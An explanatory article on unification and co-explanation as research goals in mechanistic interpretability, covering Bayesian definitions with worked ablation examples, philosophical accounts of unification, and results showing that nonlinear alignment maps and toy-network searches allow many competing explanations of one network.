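# Unification and co-explanation as research goals for mechanistic interpretability

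## What are unification and co-explanation, and who proposed them as goals?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through causal explanations in terms of their internal parts and computations. Most of its explanations cover a single behaviour, such as how a network adds two numbers or picks the right name to finish a sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed that researchers should also look for explanations that account for many behaviours with the same building blocks. They used "co-explanation" to mean how much better an explanation predicts the observed facts jointly than one by one, and "unification" to mean the co-explanation one should expect if the explanation is true. People also use "unification" more loosely for any account that covers different phenomena with the same building blocks.

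### The parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data, so no engineer writes down the method the network uses to solve its task. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers can read every weight exactly and repeat every computation but still not know how the system works.

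A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models today are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each position in the text. A transformer's components read from these lists and add their results back. Components called attention heads move information from some positions to others, and they often specialise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes an early analysis of the language model BERT in which some heads attended to the direct objects of verbs and others to the determiners of nouns, with over 75% accuracy. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If A came before B earlier in the text and A appears again, they make B more likely.

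A network's activations are the numbers it produces while it runs. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. The parts were originally features, but as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains, later work extended the word to connections between whole components such as attention heads. The same paper warns that a single head often responds to several unrelated features. Two circuits can therefore use the same head for entirely different functions, so comparing lists of heads is an unreliable way to look for unity.

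Researchers test a claim about a circuit by intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. One kind of intervention is ablation, in which they remove part of the network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) contrasts ablating a head, which shows what the network would have done without it, with visualizing the head's attention, which shows which words it attended to. Another kind is patching, in which researchers copy in activity from a different input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A researcher runs the first text and stores the activations, runs the second and notes the answer, then runs the second again with one head's activity copied from the first. If Paris becomes more likely, that head carries some of the information about the city.

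### One account or two

Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate co-explanation with two explanations of electricity and magnetism. In the first, they are separate phenomena. Electricity involves moving charges and appears as static attraction, lightning and current, while magnetism is an attraction or repulsion between materials such as lodestone and iron, and makes compasses point north. In the second, both are manifestations of one electromagnetic force. A changing electric field produces a magnetic field and vice versa, moving charges create magnetic fields, and moving magnets induce currents.

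The first account may be entirely correct about electricity and about magnetism, but it makes no predictions that connect the two. Someone who holds it and learns that a current has just started in a wire has no reason to expect a compass next to the wire to move. On the second account, the needle should swing. Such predictions come from the statements about which field produces which. The phrase "one electromagnetic force" by itself would only give the two phenomena a common name.

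The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose researchers have described a circuit for each of two tasks that a language model performs. If a single account explains both tasks using the same attention head doing the same job, then ablating that head should damage performance on both, and a result on one task is evidence about the other. Researchers can't draw these inferences from two unconnected descriptions, even if both are accurate.

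Both terms come from Wojtowicz and DeDeo's *From Probability to Consilience* (2020), a cognitive science article about why people judge some explanations better than others. They divide an explanation's fit to the evidence into descriptiveness, which is how well it predicts each fact in isolation, and co-explanation, which is how well it predicts the pattern that connects the facts. Their example is the Phillips curve. Economists saw that unemployment and inflation moved in opposite directions and proposed this as a law. Explanations that included the law made inflation look predictable from unemployment.

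Co-explanation can only be assessed with data, whereas we can assess unification beforehand by asking how tightly an explanation would connect observations if it were true. A bold theory can therefore be high in unification but turn out to have very little co-explanation when checked against data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate unification with biology's Central Dogma, which says that genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to protein. If true, it limits what can happen across a wide range of biological phenomena.

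Philosophers were interested in unification long before anyone defined it in terms of probability. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) summarises the two standard accounts. For Michael Friedman, writing in 1974, an explanation is more unifying when its generalisation covers more situations. On Philip Kitcher's 1981 account, two phenomena are unified if their explanations instantiate similar patterns of argument. The idea of shared building blocks in interpretability is arguably closer to Kitcher's account than to the probabilistic definition.

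### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Jaburi released their proposal in May 2025 as part of a more general account of how to choose between competing explanations. The question had already come up in practice, when two teams analysed networks trained on the same algorithmic task and described mechanisms that contradict each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites further examples from exhaustive studies of toy models, which found many incompatible explanations, some of them for networks with random weights.

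Before anyone compares two explanations, each has to qualify as mechanistic at all. The companion paper, which came out in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2025, gives four conditions for this:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it. Reading the chain of thought that a chatbot writes out explains the system as a whole, so it does not count.
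- Ontic: the explanation refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" has the form of a causal story, but there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. A correlation between shark attacks and ice cream sales fails here, and so does a bare appeal to the law that metals expand when heated.
- Falsifiable: it yields predictions that a test could contradict. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" yields none.

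The complete record of every calculation that a network performs on an input meets all four of these conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation. It is almost useless to a human reader because it compresses nothing and has no co-explanation or unification, since it treats every input independently.

To rank the explanations that do qualify, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. (They use "explanatory values" for what researchers prize in practice, which may differ.) The virtues come from four philosophical sources. The Bayesian source is Wojtowicz and DeDeo, who supply co-explanation, unification, accuracy, prior probability and a few related virtues. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, supplies accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which means success on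 facts that were not available when someone framed the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate Kuhn's scope with unification, so unification comes from two of the sources. From the physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Karl Popper, they take the requirement that an explanation be falsifiable and hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed while keeping its predictions. From the nomological source, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 model of explanation as deduction from general laws, they take appeal to such laws as a virtue.

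Ayonrinde and Jaburi mark simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for deciding between explanations. Unification appears in their recommendations at the end of the paper, alongside simplicity and general laws, as something that current methods neglect and that deserves more work. They therefore treat it as a research direction rather than a main criterion for choosing between explanations. Someone who applied their framework faithfully could still prefer a simple and fruitful account of one behaviour to a sprawling account of ten, and they cite conspiracy theories as bad explanations that connect everything.

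### The verdict on circuits

Under the framework, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research well for its causal, falsifiable explanations but poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws. Whether researchers find circuits by hand or with an algorithm, they focus mostly on individual circuits and much less on how circuits relate to each other or combine. When the explanations of two related tasks share internal components, researchers do not normally count this in the explanations' favour.

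The reason lies in the three criteria researchers use to judge a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network on the task. It is complete if the circuit and the network still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. It is minimal if it contains no part that the task does not need. Each criterion concerns one circuit and one task. Suppose that team X explains tasks A and B with circuits that share six heads, that team Y explains them with circuits that share none, and that all four circuits score the same. The two teams then tie, because under these criteria team X gets no credit for the overlap and team Y does not have to explain why a network would do similar work twice.

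Ayonrinde and Jaburi base this verdict on their reading of how the methods worked as of spring 2025, not on a count of published circuits. It is a claim about what researchers look for, so networks might still be full of shared parts that nobody was trying to find. If networks contain few shared parts, the habit of studying circuits one at a time would do less harm than the verdict suggests.

### Unity within a network, between networks and between sciences

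"Unification" can refer to at least three different things here, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The first is unity across tasks within one network, where the same head, feature or circuit performs the same function in several behaviours. The second is unity across networks. The field calls this universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. The third is unity across fields of science, where an explanation that researchers first developed for something else, such as a brain or a physical system, also holds inside a neural network.

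Either of the first two can be true without the other. Suppose every language model had one circuit for completing names and a separate one for completing dates, and both circuits were the same in every model. Universality would be true, but no model would reuse anything across the two tasks. Now suppose each model used a single circuit for both tasks, but the circuit's design differed between models trained from different random starts. Each model would have unity across tasks, but universality would be false.

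Interpretability researchers had already worked on universality, the second kind, with results that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mixed. They ask for the first kind as well, meaning explanations whose units recur "across different tasks and domains within a single model". Their one example is the induction head, which they say language models reuse for many tasks. They do not ask for the third kind under the heading of unification. They come nearest to it when they call separately for general laws and suggest that work such as computational mechanics, an approach with roots in physics, may supply principles that interpretability could adopt.

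### How the rubric grades a method

The grades for unification and co-explanation come from a rubric. Its object is a method of interpretability, such as circuit analysis, and not any particular explanation that the method has produced. For each virtue there are three grades, all defined in words:

| Grade | Co-explanation | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| High | The method assesses how well an explanation accounts for several observations together and rewards joint prediction | The method measures how well a single framework accounts for diverse observations and favours integrated explanations |
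| Weak | The method could take in some joint explanation but, as people now practise it, does not fully reward it | The method could recognise some unification, in a limited way or outside its typical use |
| None | The method evaluates each data point in isolation | The method gives no weight to one unified account over a string of separate ones |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that their rubric makes the grades less subjective and lets other researchers reproduce them. That seems optimistic, because the wording allows different grades for the same method. One grader could put circuit analysis in the middle row, as a method with the potential for unification outside its typical use, because a researcher can run circuit discovery on two tasks and compare the results. Another could look at what people actually publish and put it in the bottom row. The top grade for unification is also loosely defined,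 because it refers to a single framework for evaluating explanations, and such a framework can apply to everything and still produce a separate, unconnected explanation for each behaviour.

In the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define unification and co-explanation mathematically, adapting the definitions from Wojtowicz and DeDeo, and present them as a "consistent and canonical way to compute each virtue". But they never compute either one for a circuit or for their own example of electricity and magnetism, and all the grades they give for the two virtues are verbal judgements.

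## How can unification be measured?

The definitions of co-explanation and unification are short enough to work through by hand. Wojtowicz and DeDeo derive them from Bayes' rule, which says how probable an explanation is once some evidence has come in. Write $E$ for the explanation and $x$ for the evidence, which consists of separate observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is

$$\log p(E|x) = \log p(x|E) + \log p(E) - \log p(x)$$

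The first term is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to all the evidence together. The middle term is the prior, or how probable the explanation was before the evidence. The last term is the same for every explanation, so it drops out when we compare two of them.

The log-likelihood splits in two. Let $p(x_i|E)$ be the probability that the explanation gives to observation $i$ when we ignore all the others. Multiplying and dividing by the product of these gives

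$$\log p(x|E) = \sum_i \log p(x_i|E) + \log \frac{p(x|E)}{\prod_i p(x_i|E)}$$

The sum is descriptiveness and the second term is co-explanation. If the explanation treats the observations as independent, the numerator and denominator are equal and co-explanation is zero. Co-explanation is positive when the explanation makes this combination of observations more probable than it would be under independence, and negative when it makes the combination less probable.

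Unification is the average of co-explanation over all the combinations that could occur, with each combination weighted by the probability that the explanation itself gives it:

$$\text{Unif}(E) = \sum_x p(x|E) \log \frac{p(x|E)}{\prod_i p(x_i|E)}$$

Information theorists call this quantity mutual information when there are two variables and multi-information when there are more. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the explanation makes the observations independent.

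All of this assumes that an explanation gives a probability for every combination of observations. A circuit diagram doesn't do that by itself, so a researcher has to turn it into probabilities before scoring it.

### Two tasks and one head

Suppose researchers plan to ablate an attention head and check whether this harms a model's performance on task A and on task B. On the shared-mechanism account, both tasks rely on the same mechanism, but it is an open question whether this head is part of it. On the independent account, each task has its own mechanism, and a head's role in one says nothing about its role in the other. Both accounts give a probability of 0.5 to harm on task A and 0.5 to harm on task B. They differ only on the combinations:

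| Result of the ablation | Probability, shared mechanism | Probability, independent mechanisms | Co-explanation, shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms both tasks | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.85 bits |
| Harms neither task | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.85 bits |
| Harms only A | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |
| Harms only B | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |

With logarithms to base 2, the shared-mechanism account scores log(0.45/0.25) = 0.85 bits if performance drops on both tasks and log(0.05/0.25) = −2.32 bits if it drops on only one. Its unification is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. The independent account scores 0 in every case. The maximum for any account of two yes-or-no results is 1 bit.

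Descriptiveness is −2 bits for both accounts whatever the outcome, so individual results can't separate them. Someone who starts at even odds should give the shared mechanism a 64% probability after seeing harm to both tasks, but only 17% after seeing harm to just one. A mismatch changes the odds more than a match does because mismatches are very unlikely under the shared-mechanism account. Suppose the researchers repeat the test on ten heads, and the results for different heads are independent under either account. If nine of the ten match, the evidence favors the shared mechanism by 5.3 bits, or about 40 to 1. It favors the shared mechanism as long as more than about 73% of heads match.

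An ablation that harms neither task scores as high as one that harms both because each harm has a probability of 0.5. The scores differ if few heads matter to either task. For example, if each harm has a probability of 0.05, and harm to both has a probability of 0.045 under the shared-mechanism account, then harm to both scores 4.17 bits and harm to neither scores 0.07.

Unifying accounts also give researchers more to test. Ten tasks allow ten predictions about single tasks, but 1,013 about groups of two or more, including 45 about pairs. Wojtowicz and DeDeo therefore consider unifying theories easier to check.

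### Which average?

Wojtowicz and DeDeo take the average as if the explanation were true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula averages over data drawn from the set of possible observations. They may have intended the same average as Wojtowicz and DeDeo, since their prose describes precision, the larger quantity from which they derive unification, as conditional on the explanation being true. But the formula as written gives different numbers.

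To average over a set of possible observations, we have to choose their probabilities. If we weight the four results in the table equally, the shared-mechanism account scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 2.32 = −0.74 bits, although the original definition doesn't allow negative scores. If we instead suppose that real networks always give matching results, it scores 0.85 bits, more than the 0.53 it gets under its own probabilities. So this version need not equal multi-information. It also depends on how networks actually behave, which undermines the idea that we can assess unification before seeing any data. Averaging over real experiments might well be useful, but it measures something closer to expected success than to how tightly the explanation connects the observations.

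### Why unification counts as evidence

A high score would not matter much if it gave no reason to believe the explanation. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold took up this question in 2003, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that their co-explanation has the same mathematical form as his measure. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, starts from the information that one phenomenon yields about another, given background knowledge $b$:

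$$I(p_1, p_2|b) = \log_2 \frac{\Pr(p_2|p_1, b)}{\Pr(p_2|b)}$$

A hypothesis $h$ unifies the two phenomena to the extent that it raises this number:

$$U = I(p_1, p_2|h, b) - I(p_1, p_2|b)$$

The first part is what Wojtowicz and DeDeo call co-explanation. Myrvold subtracts from this the connection we would have expected anyway. He measures support for a hypothesis as the logarithm of its probability after the evidence divided by its probability before. He then shows from Bayes' theorem that the support from two pieces of evidence together is the sum of their individual supports plus $U$.

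In the two-task example, a researcher who gives the shared mechanism a 50% probability stays at 50% after seeing either harm alone. Seeing both raises the probability to 64%, which is 0.36 bits of support, all of it from $U$. If we measure support by odds instead, unification contributes the full 0.85 bits, because the shared mechanism is then compared only with the independent account. Myrvold allows both measures.

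His main historical example is the contest between the Copernican and Ptolemaic systems. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the sky, and every 2.14 years, when it is opposite the Sun, it appears to move backwards for a while. In the Copernican system, this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars. The Earth gains 1 − 1/1.88 of a lap on Mars each year, so it takes 2.14 years to gain a whole lap, and either number determines the other. In the most basic Ptolemaic system, the backward motion comes from an epicycle, a small circle that itself travels round a larger one. The epicycle could turn at any speed, so the two numbers are independent. Even if each number alone supports the two systems equally, the pair supports the Copernican system more.

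Ordinary Bayesian updating on the evidence already gives the unifying theory the credit it deserves, and Myrvold opposes adding more. This argument does not assume that nature is simple.

Ptolemy's actual system is a harder case because it included a rule that kept the planets' epicycles in step with the Sun. With that rule, it connects the two numbers as well as the Copernican system does. Myrvold replies that the bare Ptolemaic system gives no reason to expect the rule. The strengthened system therefore deserves a lower prior than the bare one, and it ends up less probable than the Copernican system unless the Copernican system had a very low prior.

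Myrvold also finds that someone could not get a high score by simply stating that both phenomena occur, because such a statement gives each phenomenon a probability of 1 and creates no dependence between them. Relabelling, which puts two phenomena under one name without connecting them, fails for a similar reason.

### A perfect explanation scores zero

Good explanations also score zero when they make every observation certain. Apart from deliberate randomness and small numerical effects of the hardware, a trained network always gives the same output for the same input and intervention. A complete and correct account of the network would therefore assign probability 1 to everything we observe. Its co-explanation would be log(1/1) = 0, and its unification would also be 0. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that co-explanation needs variation. If an explanation already makes one observation certain,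 learning another can't make the first more probable.

This is awkward for interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fault the complete record of a network's calculations for having no unification, but an account that derived all the same outputs from five reusable parts would score no higher than that record under the formula.

Myrvold faced the same problem, since Copernicus and Ptolemy both published models with every number filled in. He solves it by scoring the hypothesis before filling in the numbers. For a network, this might mean starting with the hypothesis that a single head moves names in both tasks, where the model has 100 heads and each is equally likely to be the one. If experiments on task A identify head 37, the hypothesis predicts that experiments on task B will identify it too. Under the hypothesis, the two findings together have a probability of 1/100, while the product of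 their separate probabilities is 1/10,000, so the hypothesis's co-explanation is log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits.

The filled-in claim "head 37 does this in both tasks" scores 0, but the advantage of a shared head now shows up in the prior. The claim is one of 100 ways for the shared hypothesis to be true. If each task had its own head, chosen independently, then head 37 turning up in both would be one of 10,000 possible pairs of heads.

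This keeps the comparison between explanations valid, but the score is still not a property of the finished explanation itself, because it depends on which details researchers decide to leave open. Two teams could reasonably decide differently and get different scores for the same circuit.

### The score depends on the choice of variables

Another difficulty is that the measured amount of co-explanation depends on the choice of variables. Wojtowicz and DeDeo illustrate this with an example from medical diagnosis. In one explanation they imagine, patients with a high temperature usually have low blood oxygenation, so each reading helps to predict the other. If doctors instead used a single quantity, temperature minus oxygenation, the same explanation would be less co-explanatory and more descriptive, though the sum of its co-explanation and descriptiveness would not change.

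The two-task example shows this. The researchers could record whether task A suffers and whether task B's result matches task A's, which gives the same information as recording whether each task suffers. The shared-mechanism account assigns probability 0.5 to harm on A, 0.9 to a match, and 0.45 to both. Because 0.45 = 0.5 × 0.9, the new variables are independent under this account, so co-explanation falls from 0.85 bits to 0. Descriptiveness rises from −2 bits to −1.15. The total stays at −1.15 bits, and the shared mechanism still scores 0.85 bits higher than the independent account.

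The choice of variables doesn't affect which account the evidence favours, but it does affect whether we can say that an account is favoured because it unifies. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that people usually evaluate explanations against a stable background of variables, such as temperature and oxygenation in medicine. Interpretability has no settled background, since researchers can describe the same network in terms of heads, features or the connections between components.

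A unification score is also meaningful only relative to a list of separate observations. If researchers treat "the ablation harms both tasks" as one observation instead of two, there is nothing to connect and co-explanation is zero. It would be sensible to fix the list before comparing explanations.

### Conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory traces everything to a few hidden causes, such as the conspirators' motives and meetings. It accounts for odd facts that the official story leaves out and connects seemingly unrelated events. Wojtowicz and DeDeo observe that such theories often do very well on descriptiveness, co-explanation and unification. They do badly on simplicity, which is part of the prior, because a theory that looks simple at first becomes more complicated as believers explain away contrary evidence and account for the cover-up.

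A simple explanation can have a few causes that each account for separate facts, while a unified explanation can require a complicated web of causes to connect everything. An interpretability team could produce the second kind by attributing ten behaviours to one "master mechanism" and adding an exception for every head that doesn't fit. Suppose these exceptions add 5 bits of co-explanation but take 20 bits to describe. If the prior falls by one bit for every bit of description length, the account is 15 bits worse off than before, which the unification score alone would not show.

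Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that overvaluing co-explanation may also cause the famous mistake of judging that a politically active woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description less probable, but it connects her politics with her social life. But people sometimes undervalue unification. In an experiment they cite, participants had to explain why Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, which would also account for many other things she might do. Researchers' sense of what is unifying is probably not a good substitute for the full calculation.

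### Does a common origin deserve extra credit?

The claim that one head or feature underlies several behaviours is about common origin, whereas the measures above are about information. In *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) distinguishes these two kinds of unification and asks which counts as evidence. He was responding in part to the philosopher Marc Lange, who argued in 2004 that neither kind implies the other and that common origin carries weight of its own.

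Myrvold's example involves two records of ten coin flips, which turn out to be identical. Consider three hypotheses:

- One coin: a fair coin was flipped ten times, and both records report those flips.
- Two coins: two fair coins were flipped ten times each.
- Coincidence: two fair coins were flipped ten times each and happened to give the same results.

We can predict the second record perfectly from the first under both the one-coin and coincidence hypotheses, but the records have a common origin only under the one-coin hypothesis.

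Lange's objection, as Myrvold quotes it, compares Einstein's proposal that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that light is not quantised but, by coincidence, behaves as if it were. The two hypotheses connect the phenomena equally well, but Einstein took the phenomena to support light quanta more. On Lange's view, the phenomena's common origin in light quanta must therefore have contributed something beyond the connections.

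Myrvold answers that "support" can mean either how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability or how probable the hypothesis is once the evidence is in. In the coin example, identical records raise the probability of the one-coin and coincidence hypotheses by the same factor, 1,024 times as much as they raise that of the two-coin hypothesis. But coincidence started out 1,024 times less probable than two coins, so the records only make the two equally probable. We reject coincidence because it was so improbable to begin with, and the one-coin hypothesis doesn't need extra support for positing a common origin.

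Lange also discussed a disease that causes two symptoms independently. Among patients with the disease, one symptom gives no further information about the other, so the symptoms have a common origin without any mutual information. If two separate diseases would produce the symptoms equally reliably, Myrvold says that our choice between the two explanations should depend on how common the diseases are. If more patients have both of the separate diseases than have the single one, we should bet on the two diseases.

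The two-task example can have the same structure. Suppose the head has a 50% chance of belonging to a shared mechanism, and that ablating it harms each task with probability 0.947 if it belongs and 0.053 if it doesn't. This gives the 0.45 and 0.05 in the table. The claim that the tasks share a mechanism then has 0.85 bits of co-explanation for harm to both tasks. The more specific claim that this head belongs to the shared mechanism has none, even though each harm multiplies its odds by about 18. Myrvold makes the general point that a common cause accounts for a correlation if the correlation disappears once we know the cause, but the hypothesis that there is such a cause still predicts the correlation.

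*Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”* (Lange, 2020) objects to the Bayesian strategy of crediting explanatory quality through either the prior or the likelihood. Two hypotheses may explain badly for the same reason, yet be penalized through different terms. This seems to happen with the bare and strengthened versions of the Ptolemaic system. Both leave the Sun's role in the other planets' motions unexplained, but the bare version is penalized with a lower likelihood and the strengthened version with a lower prior. Lange concludes that the strategy rewards only proxies for good explanation.

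His alternative keeps Bayesian updating but drops the idea of a fixed list of explanatory virtues. A hypothesis gains credibility if it would explain a fact in the way we have found similar facts to be explained, and if we have reason to think this fact is like them in that respect. The more satisfying explanation can still be less likely. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so they look nearly the same size from Earth. A common cause would explain this better than coincidence would, but the evidence favours coincidence.

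If Lange is right, how much unification should count in interpretability would depend on how often behaviours that look alike have turned out to share a mechanism in the networks researchers have already studied. Ayonrinde and Jaburi couldn't settle it by putting unification on a list of virtues. Myrvold's view has a similar implication, since it requires choosing a prior for shared mechanisms, and past results are the obvious basis for that choice.

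## What would show that an explanation unifies rather than relabels?

Philosophers ran into relabelling while trying to define explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 model treats explanation as deduction from general laws. They wanted it to cover cases where a broad law explains a narrower one, but in a footnote they described a difficulty they couldn't resolve. If we join Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Boyle's law of gases with "and", we get a single stronger law that implies Kepler's laws. This doesn't explain why the planets move as they do, because the deduction just gets Kepler's laws from themselves, with a law about gases added.

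A law that merely joins a law about planets to a law about gases has no co-explanation across its two subjects, like other relabellings. But interpretability researchers rarely have the probabilities needed to calculate co-explanation, and their relabellings can be much harder to spot than this one.

### Counting laws and counting patterns

Friedman proposed in 1974 that we judge unification by counting laws. *Explanation = unification?* (Roche and Sober, 2017) summarises his theory as saying that a law explains several others exactly when it reduces the number of laws we have to accept independently. Roughly, two laws are independent if grounds for accepting one aren't enough for accepting the other. The kinetic theory of gases meets this condition because the same assumptions about moving molecules yield Boyle's law, Graham's law of diffusion and other regularities that had each needed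 separate evidence. A conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law does not, because we would still have to observe planets to support one half and gases to support the other.

Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's rule also rejects good explanations. For example, physicists combine the ideal gas law with the conservation of energy to work out how the pressure of a gas changes when it expands without exchanging heat. These laws rest on separate evidence, so under Friedman's rule their conjunction looks no better than the conjunction of Kepler's and Boyle's laws. Roche and Sober point out that Kitcher never analysed what independent acceptability means. They argue that changing one element of Friedman's account answers the objection, though they also raise a new criticism of the account.

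Circuit explanations are mostly the kind Kitcher was defending. An account of how a model completes a sentence with the right name might need one claim about heads that detect repeated names and another about heads that copy names forward, each with its own experiments. Having separable parts doesn't make the account a relabelling. We can ask whether its claims together yield a result that none of them yields alone, as the gas law and the conservation of energy do, but Kepler's and Boyle's laws do not.

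Kitcher set out his own theory in 1981 and developed it in 1989. He counted patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling the blanks, and science unifies by deriving many conclusions from few patterns. Kitcher discussed an obvious way to cheat, which is to derive any fact with a single pattern from the premises that God wants it to be so and that whatever God wants is so. He therefore required patterns to be stringent, meaning that their form and filling instructions make them hard to satisfy. He also described how to detect the cheat by relaxing the instructions so that the blanks accept other expressions of the same grammatical kind. If the relaxed pattern lets us derive any sentence, the original unification was spurious.

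Some patterns in interpretability are nearly this loose. "Early heads gather the relevant information and later heads turn it into an answer" would fit name completion, addition and translation even if the tasks had nothing in common inside the network. "A head at the last position attends to the name that has occurred only once, and makes that name more likely" is much stricter, because most heads in most tasks would not fit it. Kitcher did not say how to weigh having few patterns against having strict ones, so two researchers could still disagree about how much detail to give up for wider coverage.

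### Idle parts and ad hoc parts

An explanation can also contain parts that do nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn Deutsch's requirement that explanations be hard to vary into a formula. Let $\text{Acc}(E)$ be the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the data, and let $k(E)$ be a measure of its complexity. Then $E$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

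which means that no small edit to the explanation, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols, gives a higher value.

A pure label fails this test. Suppose a team has accurate accounts of two circuits and adds the sentence "both are expressions of the model's master retrieval mechanism", from which nothing follows. Deleting the sentence lowers complexity without changing accuracy, so the account wasn't at a local maximum. However, a conjunction of unrelated theories can pass. If we delete Boyle's law from a conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, we can no longer predict anything about gases, so the conjunction can be at a local maximum. The test can therefore establish that every part of an account contributes without establishing that the parts are related.

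It also needs to require that every edit makes the value worse, not just that none makes it better. Otherwise it would allow a story in which Zeus causes the seasons. That story is easy to vary because Odin would do just as well, but swapping them changes neither accuracy nor complexity.

Some additions rescue an account from a result that would otherwise refute it. The philosopher Samuel Schindler argued in 2018 that such an addition is ad hoc if neither the theory nor our background knowledge gives us a reason to believe it. The rule that kept Ptolemy's epicycles in step with the Sun seems to be ad hoc in this sense. For an example in interpretability, suppose a team claims that tasks A and B share a mechanism, then finds that task B needs an extra head. If task B requires answers in a different format and the head handles formats, the team had reason to expect something like it. But the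 addition is ad hoc if the only reason to include the head is that the circuit fails without it.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

These problems would matter less if the standard checks on mechanistic explanations already excluded empty ones. One of the most demanding checks is causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm with its intermediate variables, then uses an alignment map to pair these variables with parts of the network or directions in its activations. To test the pairing, the researcher replaces the activity that supposedly represents a variable with the corresponding activity from another input. The network should then give the same answer as the algorithm does when the same variable is swapped. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two answers match.

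Most researchers use linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations and assign some of the new axes to each variable. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

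- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.

This works because a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm itself, as long as the network keeps inputs distinct and outputs reachable. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, and the map can look up the value the algorithm's variable should have. If every output is reachable from every layer, the map can also turn a swapped value into activations that produce the desired answer.

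Sutter and colleagues then tested how far this happens in practice. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to take two pairs of vectors and say whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, two sensible algorithms fitted much worse at the third layer than at the earlier layers. With a nonlinear map, itself a small neural network, both fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The nonlinear map exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

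They got a stronger result with four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. A nonlinear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes, although only the two larger models learn the task during training.

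A claim that two tasks use the same algorithm could therefore be trivial to establish. A researcher who fits a separate, flexible map for each task may find the algorithm in both, even in a network that can't perform either task.

The experiments also show some limits to this freedom. One algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about chance on a yes-or-no question. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the nonlinear map to only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on them, probably by memorising them. When they used 1.28 million, it didn't get past 55% even on the examples used for fitting. In another experiment, they fitted maps with one set of names and tested them with entirely different names. No map they tried worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but on the trained one the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map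 did reasonably well. So although the theorem shows that a perfect map exists, testing on unfamiliar cases can still distinguish a trained network from a random one.

### Many explanations of one network

Many explanations can fit the same network even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) assigned variables directly to neurons in a network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit.

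They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for both algorithms. These totals overstate the number of different algorithms because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations. But explanations that disagree about where a computation happens can't all be right about what a given neuron does.

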